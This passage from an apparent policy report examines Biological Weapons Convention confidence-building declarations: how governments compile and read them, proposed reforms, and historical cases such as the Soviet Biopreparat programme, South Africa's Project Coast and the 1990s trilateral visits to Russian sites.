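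Maximum-containment (BSL-4) laboratories are easier for outsiders to check, because there are few of them and researchers have mapped them independently, for example in the Global BioLabs project. An analyst could look for each mapped laboratory on its country's Form A. A laboratory missing from the form might be a concealed site, but it might also be unfinished or closed, or the government might define the highest containment level differently or might not have filed that year. Outsiders could check only the public returns, while any member government could check all of them.

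Even a perfect match would be modest evidence. It would show that governments declare the laboratories that outsiders already know about, but a concealed laboratory might be missing from both lists. The comparison would also leave out laboratories at lower levels.

Software could make consistency checks less work. In *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute paper, Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) write that nobody has yet used AI tools to support reporting under the BWC. They suggest that a government could use such tools to flag inconsistencies in its own reporting. The people Shearer and colleagues interviewed had also thought of using machine learning to find changes between returns, but doubted that there were enough returns to train a system on. This is less of a problem for general-purpose language models, which can compare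 two documents without special training. Confidentiality is a more lasting obstacle, because governments may not allow an outside company's software to process restricted returns. A program that reads only the returns would also miss the same omissions as a human reader.

### How the Johns Hopkins team conducted its interviews

Between May 2023 and January 2024, the Johns Hopkins researchers held 37 interviews with people who prepare or study the forms, asking what they thought of them. The 53 interviewees came from 24 countries. Thirty-eight worked on or with national delegations, and 15 were independent experts. The delegation members included the chair of the BWC Working Group and the officials who led its discussions on confidence-building and on verification.

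The interviewers worked from a prepared guide but let people spend more time on what mattered to them, and they promised not to attribute remarks. Four researchers then labelled passages in the transcripts and notes with 73 codes for such things as the part of the system under discussion, the speaker's attitude and the feasibility of a change. They gave priority to themes that came up in at least ten interviews, or that delegations and independent experts mentioned at clearly different rates. They also kept some topics they had chosen in advance, to avoid losing important minority views.

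The sample leans towards states that take the forms seriously. The team invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries, but about half of its invitations to delegations went unanswered and 11 states declined. Most participating states had filed for many years, although the team also sought out some that had never filed or had only recently begun. All the interviews were in English. Officials may have been guarded when discussing a politically sensitive subject with an American organisation, and their answers did not necessarily reflect their government's position.

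For these reasons, readers cannot use the study to estimate what share of BWC members holds a given opinion, and Shearer and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. When they write that "several" or "numerous" interviewees made a point, they mean only the people they spoke to. The study is better evidence of what experienced users consider problems, and why.

### Omissions, deliberate and accidental

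Many interviewees worried about false or missing information. Their greatest concern was that certain states might submit returns that conceal prohibited work. Several thought that without a legal duty, governments report only what they want to. Interviewees also thought states were unlikely to disclose anything incriminating, or anything others could not already find by other means. If they are right, the returns mostly gather known facts in one place, which saves an analyst time but gives little new reassurance.

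They also described several ways an honest return can be inaccurate. Governments differ on what counts as defence research, and key terms change meaning in translation. An official may not know that a relevant laboratory exists, particularly if it belongs to a university, a company or another ministry. Many governments have too few staff to check a return before sending it, and several delegations said they update the previous year's return. This is sensible, but it can leave old mistakes in place for years.

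A deliberate omission looks the same on the form as an accidental one. Governments could tell them apart only by asking, but the BWC has no routine procedure for reviewing a return and putting questions to the state that sent it. Only a few delegations reported using private talks to clarify returns.

The interviews do not show how common either sort of omission is. Nobody in the study checked a set of returns against the facts, and officials who suspect a rival's return may be influenced by politics as well as evidence. Still, some of the people who know the forms best do not trust all the returns, and this by itself reduces the confidence the returns can create.

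### Forms designed for large programmes

Members designed the forms in the 1980s with large, secret, state-run weapons programmes in mind. Interviewees pointed out that research that once required producing dangerous pathogens in large quantities can now be done on a much smaller scale. Floor area and staff numbers are therefore now less useful for identifying sites that a government could convert to weapons work. Vaccine plants have also become a weaker indicator, because supply chains are global and a country's factories may have little to do with the diseases that concern its government.

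The relevant skills have also spread to universities and private companies, and several interviewees mentioned the gap in coverage below BSL-4. But a country with a large research sector could have too many BSL-2 and BSL-3 laboratories to list completely, and a country with few officials could lack the staff to compile a complete list.

Other parts of the forms have lost value because the same information is now easy to find elsewhere. Scientific databases list publications, and online services report outbreaks long before the forms are due the following April.

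Capacity declarations become less useful as biology needs less space and fewer people, and this is a more serious problem for such declarations in general than a badly designed cover sheet. BWC members chose to declare floor area and staff because these were correlated with dangerous capability at the time, but technical progress has weakened the correlation. Chip counts have the same weakness, because an equally capable model may come to need fewer chips. Members could reduce the problem by revising the questions regularly, but the forms have changed little overall and not at all since 2011.

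### Who reads the returns

Governments have to read each other's returns to be reassured by them. In the 2011 debate, the researcher Filippa Lentzos observed that little was known about how states used the returns or whether they found them reassuring. Later evidence suggests that many officials who fill in the forms rarely look at those from other states.

At the end of 2024 the support unit held a workshop in Geneva for the national officials responsible for the returns. About 90 states took part, and about 60 participants answered a live poll. According to the United Nations transcript, 29% said they never looked at other states' returns, 30% hardly ever, 34% sometimes and 7% regularly. Feakes cautioned that the group was not necessarily representative. The poll may also have missed the most attentive readers, since an intelligence service could study other states' returns closely without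 the knowledge of the official who compiles its own country's return. Even so, the figures fit the interviews, in which delegations described limited reading and a shortage of time.

The support unit has neither the staff nor the mandate to analyse returns. Interviewees said that even rich governments have to be selective. They may read only the returns of neighbours, states with similar programmes or states they suspect, or only the forms on a particular subject. A small delegation may see no analysis beyond the unit's statistics.

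The work is harder because returns come in six languages and the BWC has no budget for translating them. Between 2017 and 2021, 67% of returns were in English, 11% in Spanish, 10% in French, 8% in Russian, 3% in Arabic and 1% in Chinese. One interviewee recalled earlier estimates of around US$1 million a year for manual translation, nearly half of the treaty's annual budget at the time. The electronic platform introduced in March 2024 has an optional machine translation feature. When the unit announced this feature, it worked only for public returns because it relied on outside software. Interviewees warned that a small change of wording in an unofficial translation could alter how readers judge a state's compliance.

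The lack of readers discourages participation. If officials believe that nobody uses the returns, they find it harder to justify the work of preparing one, and when fewer states submit returns, the collection is less worth reading.

### What a government gains from its own return

Many delegations told Shearer and colleagues that preparing a return helped them understand their own country. They had to identify which laboratories and ministries did relevant work, establish a contact at each, and notice changes in the law. Some found gaps in their national controls. Interviewees from poorer countries also hoped a return would show potential partners what help they needed.

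CBW Events similarly argues that compiling the form requires officials who share responsibility for biological work to talk to one another, which they otherwise seldom do. The government benefits from this even if no one else reads the return. Other states still cannot tell from it whether the government is honest, although better knowledge of its own laboratories should reduce accidental omissions.

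The people describing these gains mostly came from governments that already file, which are likely to be the ones that find filing worthwhile. But the filing records give some support. Shearer and colleagues found that of the 128 states that had sent a first return by 2020, 88 (69%) filed in at least half of the years that followed. Without the states that had filed consistently since the first five years, the share was still 60% (54 of 90). Interviewees attributed this to the first return taking by far the most work. Governments with enough staff and interest to start may also be the ones able to continue, and the figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

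### Easier filing

Most reform proposals involve a trade-off between detail and participation. More detailed questions would make returns more informative but also more laborious, so fewer states might file, while simpler forms could attract more states but provide less information. Interviewees repeatedly warned against adding to the burden, and Bhutan asked members to consult governments that struggle with the forms before changing them.

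To address the difficulty, Japan has promoted stepwise filing, in which a government submits its declaration in parts. Members had agreed to consider this approach in 2012, and supporters argue that some data are better than none. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2023) gave the example of a government that begins with only the summary of its legislation on Form E. Germany, Bhutan and the United Kingdom supported the idea in August 2025, and the British delegate noted that the electronic platform already allowed it.

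*Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (CBW Events, 2025) reports that other participants replied that partial returns should be a transition, with a full return still the aim. Their caution is reasonable, because a return consisting of Form E alone would raise the participation figure without describing a single laboratory. Form E is also among the easiest parts for a dishonest government to complete truthfully, since a country can have good laws against biological weapons and still run a secret programme. Stepwise filing therefore makes most sense as training for states with few resources. To measure openness by the totals, members would need to count full and partial returns separately.

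### More public returns and a shared review

Independent experts were especially keen for governments to publish their returns, and many delegations agreed. The main argument for publication is that universities and non-governmental groups could do some of the analysis that governments and the support unit do not. Several interviewees doubted that secrecy was necessary, since governments disclose similar or more sensitive information elsewhere, such as in international evaluations of their health systems. Some delegations suggested that a state could withhold particular parts and publish the rest. Each state can publish without the consent of others, so this reform could proceed at once.

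In 2011, Lentzos proposed a different remedy, in which members would review the returns together in a session at each annual meeting. She argued that repeated scrutiny would allow better assessments of compliance and give governments a strong reason to take the forms seriously. When two governments talk privately, everyone else is unaware of what one asked and how the other answered. Private talks also lack rules for deciding when an explanation is good enough.

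Trapp agreed in principle but expected little from such sessions at first. He thought governments that were so reluctant to publish their returns might be equally reluctant to share their analyses, and that a public review could become superficial. He had seen states discuss sensitive matters quite openly in the chemical weapons organisation when the subject was help with national laws rather than compliance. Lentzos answered that the review should begin privately and cooperatively, and that requiring publication would not yet help. In the 2024 poll, 77% of respondents saw value in some kind of collective discussion.

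In August 2025 the working group considered a more limited version, a draft paragraph under which the support unit would compile factual information from the returns. Switzerland wanted the report to cover the substance of the returns and track trends as well as numbers. Bhutan supported the idea provided the purpose was learning and not compliance benchmarking. Panama also agreed, but asked about the cost and the mixture of languages. Iran wanted the text to exclude open sources, which would let the unit summarise what governments had declared but not compare it with anything else. The unit's report would then have the same limitation as the EU's study.

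### New questions, and the dispute over Russia's additions

Several interviewees wanted better questions rather than longer forms. The forms now concentrate on high-containment space and lists of publications. These interviewees would ask for descriptions of research programmes, including those at lower containment levels. They would also ask how governments apply their laws, not only which laws exist. Such descriptions could reveal more about purpose than floor area does, but they are harder to compare between countries, and a government with a cover story could easily write one.

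Russia wants states to report military biomedical work they carry out in other countries, and it wants Form G to cover animal vaccine plants. Both proposals also appear in a 2020 working paper. Russia's delegate told the working group in August 2025 that states doing such military work abroad provide no information about it in their returns, and that this lack of transparency makes compliance harder to predict.

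Both ideas had some support among the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed, but several interviewees called them politically motivated. They particularly feared that a form for activities abroad would cast suspicion on legitimate scientific cooperation, which the treaty encourages, and that poorer countries would suffer most because they depend more on foreign partners. One interviewee would have liked the information in principle but could not take the proposal seriously, because of its apparent motive and the risk that someone would twist the answers into disinformation.

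Those objections concern how a hostile government might use the answers. They do not show that the information is worthless. A defence ministry's work in a foreign laboratory could matter to the host's neighbours as much as similar work at home. The question about motive is also separate from the design of the form. A version that covered every state's military work abroad and asked for its purpose and the host's role would be harder to dismiss as an attack on a few countries. It would still not prevent misuse of the answers, and fewer states might be willing to give them.

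Adding animal vaccine plants to Form G is less contentious. Some interviewees thought the information would be useful, partly because human and animal health are connected, and Britain said in August 2025 that it could favour expanding the form. Others said that declaring these plants might not reveal a country's disease priorities or identify factories that it could convert to weapons production. Interviewees had made the same complaint about the human vaccine plants already on the form, so it gives members little reason to leave out animal plants unless they also rethink Form G altogether.

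Members have not settled any of this. The draft before them in August 2025 included a process for reviewing the forms. Ireland, Germany, Britain and Panama supported a review, while Iran asked to delete the sentence that would set one up, arguing that updating already happened without a new mechanism. The members' annual meeting later in 2025 was entirely procedural (CBW Events, 2025), so they could not continue the argument there.

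## Case histories: what states with undisclosed programmes declared

Many of the people the Johns Hopkins team interviewed suspected that certain states file returns that conceal prohibited work. Nobody can test this on a programme that is still secret, but a few programmes have since been exposed, and what those governments declared can be compared with what defectors, journalists, public hearings or later governments revealed. The Soviet Union left the fullest record because it filed every year from 1987 while running a very large weapons programme.

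### The Soviet programme and its civilian cover

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but when it ratified the BWC in 1975, it stated that it possessed none. Its leaders had already decided to enlarge the programme. According to Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, a classified decree of 1971 began a new effort to apply modern biotechnology to weapons, and another in 1973 created Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian pharmaceutical and biotechnology enterprise. Biopreparat formally belonged to the civilian microbiological industry, but the defence ministry funded it and its head was a lieutenant general, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*.

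Smithson puts the whole Soviet programme at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians. Just under 40 of the facilities belonged to Biopreparat. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* gives similar totals and adds that the agriculture ministry employed about 10,000 scientists on weapons against crops and livestock. These figures are estimates, many of them from former staff, especially Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected to the United States in 1992. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, cautions that even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to know about the highest-level decisions.

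Many Biopreparat sites did make medical and veterinary products, some of them for export. Leitenberg, in slides for CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, puts the genuine civilian share of an institute's work at about 15%. Biopreparat also had a second cover story for staff who noticed something odd, which was that the work was defence against American weapons. It officially told only a small number that the work was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared to know this, but a senior scientist later said that only someone very naive could have failed to understand what the work was for.

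A manager could put either existing cover story on a declaration form, and an official in another ministry could then pass the form on in good faith. Leitenberg reports that in 1990 only four people in the Soviet leadership were said to know everything about the programme.

### The list of October 1987

Until shortly before the first exchange, the Soviet government had not acknowledged any military work in biology, even work the convention permitted. Its first declaration named about twenty laboratories with equipment for very dangerous organisms, four of them military, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Move Toward Pact to Ban Chemical Arms*. The US State Department's *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention; Action Request* (1988), a cable to the embassy in Moscow, lists the military entries as an institute for military medicine in Leningrad and an institute for microbiology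 with facilities in Kirov, Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Aralsk. These are five places, but the newspaper counted four laboratories, perhaps because Aralsk was a testing ground.

Sverdlovsk attracted the most attention. An anthrax epidemic killed more than 60 people in the city in the spring of 1979. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, while the United States believed that spores had escaped from a military plant. In its 1987 return, Moscow declared a military laboratory for biological defence in the city, but did not list anthrax among the agents studied there or at any of the other military laboratories.

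The American explanation turned out to be right. In 1992 the Russian authorities allowed Western scientists led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, to work in the city, and the scientists concluded that the spores had come from the military site. Anthrax was one of the main agents in the Soviet arsenal, so a list of military laboratories that showed none working with it was hard to believe. The scientists' finding does not, however, prove that staff at the site were still handling anthrax in 1987, eight years after the accident.

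### Omitted sites and false descriptions

A government can falsify a list of facilities by omitting a site or misstating its purpose. The table compares the 1987 list with the main offensive sites of the 1980s. The staff figures come from Smithson and NTI, and the sites from Leitenberg's slides and an inventory by Zilinskas.

| Part of the government | People in weapons work | Main offensive sites | Places on the 1987 list |
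|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | about 15,000 | Kirov, Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk, Vozrozhdeniye Island | Kirov, Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk, Aralsk, Leningrad |
| Biopreparat | about 30,000 | Koltsovo, Obolensk, Leningrad, Lyubuchany, Stepnogorsk | Not named in the American accounts |
| Agriculture ministry | about 10,000 | Pokrov, Vladimir, Otar, Golitsino, Tashkent | Not named in the American accounts |

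The defence ministry mostly gave false purposes for its sites. The test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea, had the code name Aralsk-7. If the entry for Aralsk referred to the test site, the Soviet Union had declared all four of the ministry's main weapons sites and described them all as defensive. By MacEachin's reasoning, a country that does not expect visitors would make this choice, because declaring a site gives it an innocent explanation.

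The Soviet declaration also omitted some facilities. Meselson, in the UNIDIR (1991) newsletter, quotes a February 1991 report to Congress in which President George H. W. Bush said that illegal work was continuing at facilities in the Soviet programme and that the declaration did not include all of them. Bush did not name the missing facilities, but they were probably under civilian ministries, since the main military sites were declared. NTI names Berdsk, Omutninsk and Pokrov among the places that Western intelligence had suspected. Berdsk and Omutninsk were Biopreparat plants, and Pokrov belonged to the agriculture ministry.

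Some of these omissions may not have broken the rules. The 1987 forms covered laboratories, and members added vaccine factories only in 1991. Until then, a state could truthfully leave out a plant that did little research but could produce weapons agents in wartime.

The cable and the newspaper do not name the sixteen or so civilian laboratories, so they do not show which Biopreparat institutes the Soviet Union declared. The most likely candidates are the institutes at Obolensk, which studied bacteria, and Koltsovo, the home of Vector. If Moscow listed them, it gave a false purpose, because Biopreparat's cover was that it did civilian work. The list was also far from complete. Even if all twenty entries had been weapons sites, it would have omitted at least twenty of the facilities in Smithson's count.

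Leaving a site out of a declaration is worse for outsiders than describing it falsely. If the site is declared, other governments at least know where it is and can photograph it, ask about it or request a visit.

### What Washington did with the list

The United States still believed that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme after seeing its declaration. Less than two months after the exchange, President Reagan's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1987) called the Soviet declaration unprecedented and a welcome step, but found that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme in violation of the treaty. It cited continued activity at suspect facilities during 1987 and reports of research on new kinds of agent. The DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency, likewise based its conclusion on the Sverdlovsk accident and on Soviet activities since the Second World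 War.

American officials used the list to question Moscow. In July 1988 the State Department told its embassy to request maps, diagrams or coordinates for the microbiology institute's sites, because street addresses were not precise enough for a country without access to the sites. It particularly wanted to know whether the Sverdlovsk laboratory was in or near "Military Cantonment 19", the compound that press reports had linked to the epidemic. Moscow replied in August and corrected its reply in December. The US State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention* (1989) describes the answer as a useful basis for further questions.

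One line on a form led to almost a year of correspondence about the location of a laboratory that Moscow had not previously acknowledged. Moscow admitted nothing about the laboratory's purpose. Drawing on this episode, Meselson proposed in 1991 that states declare each site's position in degrees, minutes and seconds and attach a map of its boundaries.

The Soviet side used the exchange in the same way. In August 1988 it asked for fuller information on every laboratory that had a biological defence contract with the US Department of Defense. The Americans offered to proceed step by step, starting with lists from both sides of the papers their declared laboratories had published in 1988. American scientists visited the declared institute in Leningrad on 7 October 1989, according to *Meeting of Working Groups of the US National Academy of Sciences* (1989).

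### Pasechnik's defection and the Soviet denial

Later that month, Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had directed the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad, one of Biopreparat's leading research centres. The American and British governments learned from him that they had been right about the violation but had badly underestimated its size.

The yearly returns may have contributed a little to that mistake, because they drew attention to the military laboratories while the larger part of the programme was in a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. But Western intelligence agencies had no reason to trust the returns, and they missed the scale of Biopreparat despite having many other sources. The secrecy of the programme and the genuine products that Biopreparat sold are more likely explanations.

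Britain did not publish what it had learned. When a member of parliament asked in March 1990 about Soviet capacity to make chemical and biological weapons, the minister, Archie Hamilton, answered only that the Soviet Union had stated it was complying with the treaty (Hansard, *Chemical and biological weapons*). In May the United States and Britain protested to Moscow and, according to Leitenberg, said they wanted to settle the matter quietly. Outsiders therefore cannot infer from a government's public silence that it believes another state's declaration.

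History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* reports, from internal documents, that Soviet leaders decided to keep concealing the programme. In *Biological weapons*, a reply to the US secretary of state, the Soviet side said "We have no biological weapons", denied that any current activity broke the treaty, and offered visits to any facility the Americans had named. Leitenberg relates that when Alibek brought Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, a written response to the protest, Karpov told him that he knew none of it was true. Alibek later called the document a lie from beginning to end.

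The Soviet claim to have no biological weapons was becoming more accurate than the rest of its denial. Leitenberg dates the destruction of the stockpile and the removal of the bomblet-filling machines to between 1989 and 1991. He writes that advanced research never stopped, and the Russian government later gave March 1992 as the end of the offensive programme. A truthful declaration of stocks at the end of 1991 could therefore have shown little or nothing while the programme was still running.

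Leitenberg also found that the Politburo, the country's top leadership, first discussed removing the stocks in 1986 because its members expected the chemical weapons treaty then under negotiation to bring foreign inspectors. The yearly biological forms do not seem to have had a comparable effect. Leitenberg writes that throughout Gorbachev's time in office, the Soviet Union falsely declared on these forms that it had only a defensive programme.

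### Russia's admission and the 1992 Form F

After the Soviet Union broke up, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme, and in April 1992 he banned it by decree. Form F, which covers past programmes, came into use that year, so Russia had to describe its offensive work. Its return acknowledged that such work had taken place. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that in September Grigory Berdennikov, a deputy foreign minister who had received the Western protest in May 1990, said at a news conference that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty with a programme of offensive research and development that ran from 1946 until March 1992.

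Other governments and specialists disputed how complete the return was. Berdennikov spoke of research and development, but Form F also covers production and stockpiling. NTI describes large yearly production of several agents to maintain stockpiles. Leitenberg calls the 1992 return a débâcle and wrote, about two decades after it, that Russia had still not supplied a summary that met the form's requirements.

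In 2006, Nicolas Isla, a researcher in Hamburg, compared several countries' Form F declarations with open sources. He graded their openness on eight subjects, including research, testing, production, stockpiling, military doctrine and the conversion of old facilities. A country received the lowest grade for a subject if it gave no information or appeared to contradict what was publicly known. Rappert and Gould (2014), in *Biological Weapons Convention*, cite his conclusion that countries with a long record of active support for the treaty are not necessarily open about their past. Isla recommended keeping the free-text answers but requiring every state to cover certain subjects.

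After Yeltsin admitted the programme, the Soviet returns of 1987 to 1991 served as written proof that the state had deceived the other members every year on a form meant to build trust. Russia seems to have faced few consequences. Its talks with the United States and Britain on opening the old sites ended in 1996 without establishing that Russia was complying. According to NTI, many of the officers who had run the Soviet programme kept their influence over biological defence, and some controlled the commission that was supposed to oversee disarmament.

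Russia has also retreated from its admission. Zilinskas writes that after Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials began to say that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive. That claim contradicts Russia's own statements of 1992. Other governments can point to the contradiction, but it does not help them find out what the military institutes do today.

### South Africa's unchanged declaration

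South Africa had a chemical and biological warfare programme called Project Coast between 1981 and 1995. The apartheid government aimed it largely at the African National Congress and its supporters. Much about the programme is public because of a Truth and Reconciliation Commission hearing in the late 1990s, the trial of the programme's head, and a 300-page history that UNIDIR and a South African research centre published in 2002. The history, co-written by Chandré Gould, shows that the biological work was both offensive and defensive.

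By 2014 South Africa had still not declared any offensive biological research on Form F. Rappert and Gould searched the documents of BWC meetings from 2007 to 2012 for other members' reactions and found little or no mention of it. Their interviewees estimated that between 1% and just under 10% of delegates knew about the old programme.

Interviewees also disagreed on what there was to declare. One official said the programme had not really been offensive, because it aimed to find assassination weapons, and another had often doubted that the state had been in charge of it. Rappert and Gould suggest that some diplomats may have taken "offensive" to mean use against other countries. Article I gives little support for that reading, because it bans agents that have no peaceful or protective justification, whoever the target is. But if a form leaves the word undefined, a government can choose the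 narrower meaning without feeling that it has lied.

This declaration is unlikely to have misled anyone who took an interest, since the facts were available in libraries and court records. It also did not reduce trust in South Africa, which had been an active and respected member since the end of apartheid. Rappert and Gould infer that other states based their confidence on something other than the form. If so, an accurate declaration might also have had little effect on that confidence.

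They decided against publicly pressing South Africa to correct its return. A challenge in Geneva might have produced a new Form F, but they feared it would also make other governments more guarded in their declarations. The absence of any penalty makes honest disclosure less risky, but it also means that a state faces almost no consequences for filing a false return.

### American projects missing from the forms

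In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that US agencies had carried out secret projects to learn how an adversary might make and deliver biological weapons. The government had not described them in its yearly returns. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore lawful. Critics replied that part 2 of Form A exists to make defence programmes visible, and that secrecy about work so close to the limits of the treaty would make other countries suspicious. The report appeared less than two months after the United States rejected the draft inspection protocol.

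The wording of the forms partly supports the American position. A state has to declare its national defence programme, and the United States did declare a large one. But the separate facility sheets cover only sites with a substantial share in the programme, and a small project at a contractor or an intelligence agency can fall below that threshold. The critics' case rests more firmly on the purpose of the exchange than on its wording. The Arms Control Association's *BWC 2006* argues more broadly that states must be open about activities with a high potential for misuse, particularly in biological defence.

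The American returns misled anyone who read them as a full account of US defence research. In 1988 the Soviet Union had asked for information on all laboratories with Pentagon contracts, a request that covered much the same part of the system. The KGB, the secret police, had also told Soviet scientists that the United States still had a weapons programme, but never showed them any evidence. Secret defence projects make such claims easier to believe, even when they are false.

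The American case also makes other omissions harder to interpret. If governments that are not building weapons leave sensitive projects out of their returns, an undeclared project in another country is a reason to ask questions, but not proof of a violation.

### US compliance reports on Russia and China

The US government has continued the series of reports to which Reagan's 1987 report belonged. In the April 2024 edition, the State Department assessed that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating the treaty. It also complained that Russia's returns since 1992 had not satisfactorily shown what became of the Soviet programme. It described Chinese research with possible military uses, and said that it could not determine whether China had eliminated a weapons programme that the United States believes China once had. China has never mentioned such a programme in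 its returns.

Both governments reject the charges. Russia says it has no stockpile and does not illegally develop or produce biological weapons. China says it has never had biological weapons and fully meets its obligations, and it blames the United States for blocking a verification system.

American officials use Form F in much the same way against both Russia and China, but the argument is considerably stronger in Russia's case. Russia admitted in 1992 to having had an offensive programme, so the missing detail is a gap in its own account. China has made no such admission. Its blank form supports neither side, because a country would leave Form F blank if it had never had a programme or if it wanted to hide a past one. The accusation against China depends on intelligence, most of which is not in the public report.

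Each finding in the older reports needs to be judged separately. Reagan's 1987 report repeated the charge that the Soviet Union had been involved in using fungal toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Meselson wrote in 1991 that the evidence had collapsed. Laboratories in several countries had failed to confirm the toxins, and the yellow material that witnesses collected was bee droppings in every case where it was properly examined. Leitenberg's later history of the Soviet programme also found no production of these toxins. The 1987 report was therefore right about the Soviet weapons programme and very probably wrong about the toxins, and a reader could not have used the yearly forms to tell which claim was right.

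### The cases that nobody can study

According to UNIDIR, about 25 states are thought to have had an offensive programme at some time in the past century, mostly for short periods. Many of these programmes provide no evidence about the declaration forms. The United States, for instance, ended its programme in 1969, before the convention existed.

The remaining cases are an unusual sample because all of them were exposed, whether by Pasechnik's defection, the end of apartheid, a newspaper investigation or, in Iraq, inspectors. A programme whose staff stayed loyal and whose government stayed in power would not be in the sample, and its returns might look ordinary. The forms may therefore have failed more often than the record shows.

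Successes are even harder to see. An accurate return from a state with no weapons programme leaves nothing to uncover. A government may also have considered starting a programme and decided against it partly because it would have had to lie every year or explain a new laboratory to its neighbours, but such decisions usually leave no trace. Even if a document recorded one, historians would find it difficult to separate the influence of the forms from that of cost, fear of retaliation or doubts about the weapons' military use.

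For these reasons, nobody can work out from the case histories how often states with undisclosed programmes file clean declarations. The figure used for this rate in the earlier examples was invented.

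## Inspections and trial visits: what access adds to a declaration

For a few years in the 1990s, foreign specialists could check what some governments had said about their biological sites. They entered Soviet and Russian institutes by invitation, and Iraqi ones under orders from the UN Security Council. During much of the same period, BWC members drafted rules that would have made visits routine for all members, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

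### Inside Biopreparat, January 1991

After Pasechnik's defection, American and British pressure led President Gorbachev to invite a joint team to visit Biopreparat sites. David Kelly, who headed microbiology at Porton Down, Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment, took part in that visit and every later one in the series. He described the visits in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to check compliance with treaties. Much of the public record rests on his account because the teams' own reports were still classified when he wrote.

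The two sides first had to agree on the sites, the length of each visit, the size of the team, the vaccinations its members needed and what they could record. The talks gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up the institutes and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the team visited four institutes, at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad. Officials at Obolensk closed the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol test chambers, citing a quarantine that Kelly considered spurious. Scientists, including defence researchers, use these chambers to study how an agent behaves when sprayed into the air. But some of the Soviet chambers could also withstand explosions inside them, which is much harder to explain as medical research.

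At Koltsovo, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the visitors did not believe their hosts, who said that the test chambers were agricultural equipment and the milling machines were for grinding salt.

Even with months to coach senior staff and lock doors, the hosts could not hide everything. A test chamber built into a building was hard to remove, and the equipment did not fit the stated purpose. A declaration form would show such a mismatch only if the government filling it in chose to mention the equipment.

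However, the visits are not a fair test of how often inspectors would detect cheating, because the team chose institutes that Pasechnik knew well and whose work he had described. Kelly considered such intelligence essential for planning the visits and judging the hosts' explanations. A team that picked sites at random from a list of declared laboratories would have known far less and might have accepted the explanation about salt.

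### Return visits and the end of the talks

The Soviet side had asked for return visits before the first visits began. In December 1991 its experts toured four American sites, three of which had contributed to the weapons programme that the United States gave up in 1969. They found ruined storage bunkers, old fermenters and derelict weapons-filling lines at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, and claimed that the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve. Kelly thought this was an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. The episode also shows that a visit can produce suspicious-looking evidence against a state that has ended its weapons programme. The condition of the equipment mattered more than its presence, and each side had political reasons to interpret it differently.

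The three governments formalized the visits in September 1992 with a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement. Russia agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, provided the visitors respected commercial secrets. The working arrangements required 24 hours' notice, though transport problems sometimes extended this over a weekend. The arrangements also restricted sampling and recording, and later rules limited each visit to two days.

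American and British teams visited Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993 and Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that interested the visitors. Russia insisted that each site ended at its legal boundary, and would open a neighbouring organisation only if the visitors gave up one of their four sites. Meselson's proposal that states attach a map to each declared laboratory would have helped, because a declared address is of limited use if a government can decide afterwards which buildings it covers.

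Even so, the teams found signs of past weapons work at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk. These included large production halls hardened against attack, aerosol test chambers, space for weapons-filling lines, and higher containment than the current work needed. None of this was what Kelly called a "smoking gun", but it confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites.

Russia's return visits in early 1994 were to two sites of the drug company Pfizer, at Groton in Connecticut and Vigo in Indiana, and a US government animal disease laboratory. The United States had prepared to produce anthrax at Vigo at the end of the Second World War. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have compromised commercial interests. Evans Medical in Liverpool, which had packaged anthrax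 vaccine for British troops, handled the Russian requests comfortably with help from government advisers.

Kelly called the demand for reciprocity the first step in the erosion of American and British confidence in the process. An inquiry into one country's violation had become an exchange in which Russia could answer every suspicion with one of its own. But he also thought reciprocity kept the process going, because it made the visits easier for Russia to accept. Russia's refusal to open its military sites, where the core of the programme lay, seems to have done more damage. In April 1994 the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own past programmes, and Russia offered nothing in return. Its presentation that October fell far short of what they expected. By then the American and British governments had other business with Russia that was more likely to succeed. The last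 step in the process was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the US secretary of state never answered.

Kelly wrote that the agreement had "failed dramatically" because Russia never accounted for its programme, but he also called it a significant achievement. Some equipment at Obolensk was destroyed and some plants changed their use, although Russia's economic collapse may explain part of this. Directors who had run illegal work stayed in their posts. Western experts, with partial access and no full account from Russia, disagreed about whether the programme was active, dormant or finished. Kelly also warned that a host who abuses restrictions on access can leave visitors more suspicious than before.

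### Al Hakam

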